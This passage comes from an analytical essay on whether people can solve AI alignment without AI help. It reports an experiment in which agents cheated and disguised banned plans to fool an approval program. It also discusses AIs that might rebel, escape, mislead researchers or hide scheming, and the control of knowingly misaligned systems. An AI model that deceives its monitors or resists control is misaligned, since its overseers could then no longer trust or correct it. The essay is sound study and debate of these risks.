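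People could not watch all the video from a large research programme. The seven participants produced more than 80 hours of it, and the team had watched only part when they published. Fifty theorists working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would produce a million hours. The judge would probably need an AI to review the video, and would then have to trust its report.

AI agents can leave a fuller record than people can, because their written reasoning can be saved and inspected in a way that a theorist's reasoning can't. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and kept its code and written reasoning. Through monitoring, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In eight of these, the agent had tried to mislead the program that approved proposals, for instance by disguising a banned plan as something generic. Someone who read only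 the descriptions might have missed the deception.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure AI's part in AI research and development across the company, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a range from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3 AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

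Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to do the rating. It concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders may later be able to check the figures, since Anthropic plans to give third-party evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But even an accurate index would give only overall proportions. Less than a tenth of the work was below AL3, and the published percentages don't show whether a particular idea came from that part.

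The judge could also ask researchers how much AI had helped them, but people are bad at estimating this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, METR, which evaluates AI systems, cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging what they would have done without them.

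The most convincing evidence may be an early date, such as 2017 for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A team that finishes its theory today doesn't have this evidence.

### Doing the work again without AI

If a second group reached the same result without AI, people did not strictly need AI for it. If the group was also quick enough, people did not need it in practice either. A failure would be much weaker evidence that people needed AI, since the group might have been unlucky, less able, or too quick to give up, and no number of failures would prove that AI was strictly necessary.

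The second group also must not know the result, because even a hint about the answer can save years of work. For example, anyone who learned only that Erdős's unit-distance conjecture was false would know to look for a counterexample.

A fair repetition therefore requires secrecy, which is hard to maintain even with care. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Martin Hairer, one of the First Proof organisers, overlooked a partial proof of his problem on an archived copy of his own website. In alignment, secrecy would also be dangerous. If an AI found a method that made superhuman systems safe, it would be reckless to withhold the method from developers for ten years to see whether people could find it themselves.

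Researchers could instead isolate themselves from the beginning, working offline with papers and software from before 2020. If they solved alignment, that would be excellent evidence that AI assistance isn't strictly necessary. But they would give up useful work that people had done since 2020. If they ran out of time, the isolation might be the reason, so their failure would be weak evidence that people need AI in practice.

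### Help that nobody asked for

Researchers who don't isolate themselves get some help from AI without asking for it, much of it through software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 2.6 million public code changes a week, or 4.5% of the total, on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A theorist who updates her plotting software may therefore be running code that an AI wrote, even if she has never used a chatbot.

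AI also helps people find what others have written. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 of Erdős's problems into the "solved" column of a public list, and Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. This help began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem that looked too easy to be open, and it gave him a reference to a solution. He had found such references through Google before, with enough searching. Once or twice, an AI pointed Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. The result may have been entirely human work, but he might not have found it without AI.

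Ideas are the hardest kind of help to trace. Someone can read an AI-written paper, forget it and later think of its main idea as her own, and there are no logs of her thinking to search. Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about an AI, Aletheia. They searched its logs to make sure that it hadn't copied solutions from the literature, but conceded that it might have absorbed some during training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

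### Background or assistance?

A judge needs a rule for separating assistance from background, meaning the things that any researcher may take for granted. If every contribution from AI counted as assistance, nobody who used a computer after about 2025 could claim to have worked unaided. But if none counted, a team could take its central idea from an AI's paper and still make that claim.

A rule that counts only the help somebody requested for the project can exclude more important help than it counts. Suppose an AI has written an enormous Lean library about learning agents, for no particular project, and it saves our theorist twenty years. Under this rule the library is background, but a graph she asks a chatbot to draw for her paper is assistance, even though she could have drawn it herself in an hour.

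A better rule looks at what it would take to replace the help. Help from AI is background if people could replace it with their own work, or with something people had already made, and still finish in time. Otherwise it is assistance. Here are some cases in which the theorist has a year to spare:

| What AI contributed | What she would have to do without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A correction to her plotting software | Install an older version | Background |
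| A script that draws one graph | Spend an hour writing it | Background |
| A reference that an ordinary search would also have found | Search for another day | Background |
| A result in an obscure paper that she would never have looked at | Prove it herself | Background if the proof is easy, otherwise assistance |
| A library that would take people twenty years to write | Write it, or find a way around it | Assistance, unless there is a short way around |
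| The central idea, which she read in an AI-written paper | Have the idea herself | Assistance, unless she would soon have had it |

The rule has to apply to all the help together. Let U be the work that people did, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the extra work they would have needed to replace each piece of help. The help is background only if

U + R₁ + R₂ + … ≤ B,

where B is the amount of work that people can do in time. Suppose that AI gave the theorist 300 small pieces of help, each of which saved her two working days. Any one of them looks trivial, but together they saved her 600 days, or about two and a half working years. With only one year to spare, she would have missed the deadline without them.

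If the question is whether AI was strictly necessary, there is no deadline for people to do the work themselves. Even the library is then background, and only ideas or results that people could never have reached by themselves count as assistance.

The judge can test the rule directly for software by asking the team to rerun its calculations with versions from before AI wrote any of the code, and checking whether the results change. The team can't forget an idea it got from AI, so she has to estimate how long its members would have taken to think of it themselves, and people are bad at that kind of estimate.

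The estimate gets harder as AI's influence spreads. Suppose a student learns logic from a chatbot and twenty years later proves an important theorem about safe agents. If she could have learned the same logic from a textbook, the chatbot's lessons are background. But perhaps the chatbot identified a talent that her teachers had missed, and she would otherwise have chosen another career. Her proof would not reveal this, and she might not know it herself.

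## Does the disagreement disappear once the line is drawn?

Two people who draw the line in different places can contradict each other without disagreeing about anything else. In 1907 the American philosopher William James described a similar quarrel, about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always facing him with the trunk between them. The quarrel was over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

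David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a test for disputes like this, called the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to say what they disagree about without it. If they can, at least part of the dispute is real. If they can't, it is verbal, unless the language has no other words for the subject. People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without using that word, about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if the argument is about whether Pluto is a planet, the two sides may find that they agree about everything else.

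The restated disagreement also has to be part of the original one. Roughly, if the two sides settled it either way, they should then agree about the original question. Without this condition, any two people who disagreed about anything would pass the test.

Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over.

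### Banning the words "AI assistance"

Suppose a theorist says that people can align superhuman AI unaided, and a critic replies that they will need AI. We ask both to say what they expect to happen without using "AI assistance", "unaided" or any synonyms. The theorist expects people to choose the definitions and find the strategy, while SAT solvers go through the cases and Lean checks the result. The critic says he meant the same thing, since nobody will ever get through the cases by hand and people will need programs that can reason. Each now accepts everything the other says, so they disagreed only about whether to call a SAT solver AI.

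Another critic might use the same words to mean that people won't find the right definitions in time unless a language model suggests them. The theorist thinks people will find them in time without that help, and she can say so without using any banned word. Settling that question would also settle her original dispute with this critic, so the dispute is substantive. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing and what else they agree on.

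Two researchers can also seem to agree that people need AI when one means the theorem prover Vampire and the other means ten thousand automated scientists.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the ambiguous word with several numbered ones, each with a fixed meaning. For "AI assistance", the natural replacements are lists of permitted tools. The necessity claim then becomes a separate claim for each list, that people with only the tools on that list could not find a way to align superhuman AI before somebody builds it.

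The lists limit how people may search for a method, not the method itself, which will have to run on computers. Every list that allows computers also allows researchers to train and run AI systems to study them, which is different from using them as collaborators. Few of the people in the table have answered this exact question, so most of the answers there are inferences from what they say about closely related ones.

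| Permitted tools | Do people need more than this? | Who would say yes or no | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | Yes, trivially | Both camps would say yes | Nobody could train a network or run an experiment on one |
| Computer algebra, solvers, provers and proof assistants | Plausible | Carlsmith leans towards yes; Kosoy hopes not, but doesn't know whether there is time | A complete theory from people who worked this way, or their rate of progress on the problems they have listed |
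| Narrow models as well | Plausible | Carlsmith still leans towards yes; somebody who expects such models to help make people smarter might say no | A conceptual problem that people solved thanks to such a model, or a safe way to enhance researchers |
| Language models as well, if people check their output | Contested | Greenblatt would probably say yes; Wentworth, who expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck, might say no | Researchers' progress with and without the models, counting the hours they spend on checking |
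| Research agents as well | Contested | Rogero and Lermen, whose arguments come below, would say yes; Carlsmith and Greenblatt hope not | The agents' record on conceptual problems whose answers people learn later, and tests for sabotage |

Nobody has to use a permitted tool, so if a long list of tools isn't enough for people to align AI, a shorter list generally won't be either. (A tool that misleads its users can be an exception. The Duluth students, for example, gave up on good problems because an AI had called them hard.) We can therefore describe most people's views by the point in the table where their answer changes from yes to no.

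The theorist and the first critic both answer yes for working without computers, and may both answer no for working with solvers and Lean. Their disagreement does not appear in the table. The table still leaves others plenty to disagree about, and they can do so without using the words "AI assistance".

People who agree on where to draw the line can still disagree about whether humans are able to do the conceptual work. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists, who fund and staff much of the field, had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. Yudkowsky asks how people who can't tell which of two humans is right, when he considers both honest, will judge the claims of an AI that may be lying. This is a good question, but it also raises a problem for people who want to do without AI. Carlsmith points out that if such disagreements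 would persist after far more research, important decision-makers could still be wrong about alignment, however much time and coordination people had.

They can also disagree about how long people have. A ban on large training runs would give people more time, but improving algorithms would limit how much. According to Scher and colleagues, these improvements have been cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today and that governments ban runs above 10²⁴. At that rate, developers could legally train an equally capable system in a little over four years, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. A single discovery could shorten that time. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone provided about two years' worth of this progress. This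 is why the MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. How much time it would give people therefore depends on whether governments can stop researchers from finding better algorithms, or at least from working on them.

Strict necessity sets no deadline, so it depends only on whether people need some idea that they would never find, or would never recognise if they found it.

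### If people could do it, could AI do it sooner?

The last disagreement is about whether people could rely on a research agent, even if it could finish the work in time. Carlsmith's main argument for automating alignment research instead starts by supposing that people could do all of the work themselves.

He compares the humans-only path with one on which people first build what Leike calls an "alignment MVP". The letters stand for "minimum viable product", and the product is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The argument goes like this:

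- An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely and well, so it would count as an alignment MVP. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
- If people can work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, they can also work out how to build an MVP.
- An MVP would then do the remaining research at least as well as people do, and faster.

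So if human labour is enough, AI labour of human quality is enough too. Carlsmith also expects AI labour to succeed sooner, because he thinks an MVP would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence.

The two conclusions, "enough too" and "sooner", don't have equal support. "Enough too" follows almost from the definitions. "Sooner" depends on how much of the whole problem people have to solve before they have an MVP. Let W be the work that people would need to do alone, as before, and let M be the part they must finish before they have the MVP. If the MVP then works s times as fast as people, the total time is

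M + (W − M) ÷ s.

Suppose W is 60 years of work by the whole field. If M is 20 years and the MVP is ten times as fast, people finish in 20 + 40/10 = 24 years instead of 60. But if M is 55 years, they finish in 55.5 years, so the AI saves them only four and a half years and they may already have missed the deadline. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in safely automating research at the level of the best humans. He is sceptical, because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own.

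The formula also assumes that everything people learn while building the MVP helps with the rest. Any work needed only for the MVP adds to the total. Carlsmith's example of when not to get help from AI is folding laundry, which is quicker than building a robot to do it. He thinks alignment is different because it is hard for people to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and the AI is much easier to build than the full solution.

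A high s isn't guaranteed either. One reader, commenting on Lermen's *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* (2025), thought AI was unlikely to make research more than three times as fast, because skilled people would have to spend so much time telling good research from work that only looks good. With s = 3 and M = 20, the total in our example is about 33 years. That would still be a large saving, but the same reader thought AI could plausibly slow research down if the people checking it sometimes missed mistakes. The commenter admits that the estimate is a guess, and another reader expected better tools to make checking much faster.

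Carlsmith argues that the humans-only path doesn't answer the worry about checking. If people can align a superintelligence by themselves, they must be able to recognise good alignment research by other people, but they may not be able to recognise it when an AI has produced it. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get things right, which makes her work easier to judge. They may not have such a reason for an AI. An MVP does its research safely by definition, so the argument doesn't establish whether people would know that they had one.

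There is also a limit on how much AI help can go into building the MVP. Carlsmith notes that if people need a lot of help with conceptual research before they can build it, that help has to come from something other than an MVP, or the plan is circular. He is cautiously optimistic that they won't need much, because he expects the work to be mainly experiments.

### Would such an AI already be too dangerous?

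Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, argues against the idea that people could have such an AI safely. He starts from Greenblatt's thought experiment, in which AI systems outdo the best human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, and do what their developers want almost perfectly. Rogero argues that such systems might be able to take over the world, because language models work fast and are widely used. He puts the chance of that at about 60%.

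He is more confident, at over 90%, that an AI able to solve alignment would be able to ask itself why it should. Instructions from people always contain conflicts and gaps, and an AI can't stop to ask about every one. An AI that handles them well must be good at understanding and reconciling competing aims, so it would probably be good at understanding its own. Its job would also be to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AI systems, so it would find out if its aims differed from ours.

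On this view, a less capable AI wouldn't be much use. Rogero quotes a colleague's list of what might happen if people asked a slightly superhuman AI to solve alignment. It might be stumped. It might realise that helping isn't in its interest, and refuse or try to escape. It might be confidently wrong, as people might be. Or it might visibly get nowhere. Rogero doubts that there is a level of capability between too weak to help and too dangerous to use, and thinks companies would rush past it if there were. He gives them a 2% chance of finding that level and staying there.

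Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, replied in the comments that he imagines getting useful work from AI systems that know they are misaligned, rather than relying on them not to notice. Carlsmith considers this too, but only as a frightening last resort. People would restrict such a system to work they can check very thoroughly, stop it from doing damage in the meantime, and try to learn enough to replace it with one they can trust. He asks whether Einstein could have deliberately misled other physicists if they had been looking out for it, and then whether a team of somewhat cleverer Einsteins could. Experiments would have made this harder, but they would have had much more freedom to mislead in conceptual research, where people have only arguments to go on.

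In his reply, Greenblatt agrees that the systems in the thought experiment would pose a serious threat and would often come to understand their own motives. He also says he isn't proposing to automate safety research fully with AI systems too weak to rebel successfully. But he asks why Rogero assumes that the systems have bad aims. Rogero answers that this is part of the premise, because people who could build a powerful AI without bad aims wouldn't need it to solve alignment for them.

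This answer works only if aligning an AI researcher is about as hard as aligning a superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks it may be much easier to align a system that is only just capable enough to take over the research. Rogero was surprised by this and asked whether by "align" he meant an AI that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after reflecting on them. Greenblatt said no. He meant an AI that reliably pursues the intended aims in practice when people leave safety research to it, and that doesn't start to conspire against them as it comes to understand itself better.

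So the dispute was partly verbal, and the disputed word was "aligned" rather than "AI assistance". If we ban that word, as Chalmers would have us do, Rogero and Greenblatt could agree that nobody will soon build an AI that shares human values completely. They would still disagree about whether people can build one that does excellent safety research and doesn't turn against them. Rogero suspects that thoroughly aligning even a weak AI would require such deep understanding that most of it would carry over to superintelligence. In the formula, he thinks M is nearly as large as W, so he can accept that an MVP is possible if people can align superintelligence alone, but deny that it would save them much time. Greenblatt thinks M is a good deal smaller for his less demanding kind of alignment.

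Rogero's argument gives strong reason to think that a capable AI would discover any bad aims it had, but much less reason to think that every AI short of complete alignment would have aims worth rebelling for. Rogero says he believes the second claim, but mostly leaves its defence to later essays. Carlsmith's later *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets the standard nearer to Greenblatt's. Carlsmith wants people to have enough control over AI systems' motives and options to use the systems' labour safely.

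Evidence from existing systems can't settle this. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* finds it encouraging that present models can't hide scheming in their written reasoning unless trained to, and that nobody has caught them planning to take over the world. The essay concedes that the models may lack such plans because they aren't yet able to carry them out. There is also some evidence of small-scale dishonesty, such as when a Claude agent disguised a banned plan in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An agent that does this may have no larger ambitions, but people wouldn't want to take its word about the next agent's honesty.

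Scher and colleagues think automated alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. They call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble" because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones are more dangerous.

Lermen is more pessimistic about the problem itself. He compares alignment to an excavation where nobody knows what lies below the surface. If it is all sand, enough people or machines with shovels will clear it. He thinks there is more likely to be bedrock under the sand, which only breakthroughs far beyond human ability will get through. In that case, no amount of human-level AI labour would help. But if he is right, people couldn't do it alone either, and the premise of Carlsmith's argument is false. Lermen reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect that only a superhuman AI could solve alignment,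 and that such an AI would be too dangerous to trust. They are among the strongest opponents of using AI to align AI, yet their view is closer than anything Greenblatt says to the claim that AI help is strictly necessary. They and Greenblatt may largely agree that people as they are now can't finish the work alone, and disagree about whether any AI that could help would be safe to use.

### What follows for a ban on AI improving AI

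Suppose governments forbid AI systems to do AI research, which includes alignment research, until people have solved alignment. If people can't solve alignment without the forbidden systems, they can never meet the condition for lifting the ban. Exempting some tools fixes this only if people can solve alignment with those tools. An exemption for Lean would help mathematicians a lot, but if people need research agents and those remain banned, they still can't meet the condition.

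The exempt tools must also be safe to use before anyone has solved alignment. Solvers and proof assistants are safe enough but may leave too much for people to do, and the research agents that can do more of the work may not be safe. Rogero's argument implies that no list of AI tools is both sufficient and safe, in which case the ban has to last until people find another way, such as making researchers more intelligent. Greenblatt and Carlsmith think a suitable list might exist, or that people could work to make one possible.

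Carlsmith's opponents could accept part of his argument about this choice. He says that if people could hold AI back for a very long time, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the labour they trust most, which for a while would probably be human. But he thinks that even then they might do best to aim for an MVP rather than go straight for a safe superintelligence. A ban with a fixed list of exempt tools would rule that out. He would presumably prefer a ban whose list could grow as people learned which systems to trust.

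The MIRI draft would not require people to solve all of alignment with the exempt tools before the halt is lifted. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution. But people would have to reach that consensus before anyone was allowed to build a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky is right about how poorly people judge such questions, this may be the hardest condition to meet, and a longer halt would not necessarily make it easier.

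Which tools the draft exempts also depends on when governments sign it. Existing models could stay in use, so people would still have some capable AI tools. However, Scher and colleagues add that once somebody has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control the running of AI systems as well as their training. Anthropic estimates that AI already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, under human supervision. If that share keeps rising, governments that wait may have to forbid tools that alignment researchers depend on.

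Under any such ban, people would have to argue about words again. Chalmers points out that some verbal questions matter a great deal, because courts have to decide what counts as murder or whether someone has kept a contract. The theorist and her first critic can stop arguing about whether a SAT solver is AI once they see that they agree about what it does, but a judge applying ControlAI's bill would still have to decide, since the answer may determine whether the theorist has committed a crime.

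### Could a treaty permit narrow AI?

Exempting narrow models is an obvious compromise, and even some people who want the strictest ban have considered it. In his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if he could write the law freely, he might allow one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and they could not train it so far that it started to talk or plan. He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban at all.

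The exception could help alignment researchers only indirectly. Carlsmith quotes a later remark in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI that searches for proteins to make adults more intelligent, so that cleverer people could work on alignment. Yudkowsky adds that a very smart system that understands biology isn't safe either, and that people who tried this would probably die. The idea is attractive because, unlike an AI that works on alignment, such a system would not need to know about human psychology, computer security or the ways in which AI can fail. Carlsmith agrees that narrower research is safer in this respect, but he points out that today's leading models have already learned about these subjects from the internet, so developers would have to train models quite differently to get the full benefit.

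Rogero and Greenblatt discussed the same question in the comments on Rogero's essay. Greenblatt had argued that weaker AI systems could still improve matters, for instance by helping to enhance people or gain time. Rogero replied that people could pursue both aims without AI, and that such indirect benefits wouldn't justify letting companies continue. But he added that he might support narrow AI for enhancing people if a treaty could specify it "without leaving enormous exploitable loopholes", which he thought might be possible. Greenblatt answered that, whether or not companies should continue, he was arguing only that more work on making capable AI systems trustworthy would reduce the risk. Neither of them said how a treaty might close the loopholes.

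Scher and colleagues offer part of an answer. Under their draft, inspectors would confirm that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. If the inspectors could recognise new methods, this would stop developers from using a supposedly narrow project to try out a new algorithm that would also improve general systems.

It would be harder to stop a permitted model from becoming more general by small steps. Suppose a company trains a model on protein data under a biology exemption. Its scientists want to ask the model questions in English, so they train it on research papers. Then they want it to choose the next experiment, which requires planning, and to write code to analyse the results. Each addition has a good medical reason, and the model may never train on any AI research. Yudkowsky's conditions would stop the company at the first addition, when the model began to answer questions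 in English. They would also rule out most of what would make the model useful as a research assistant.
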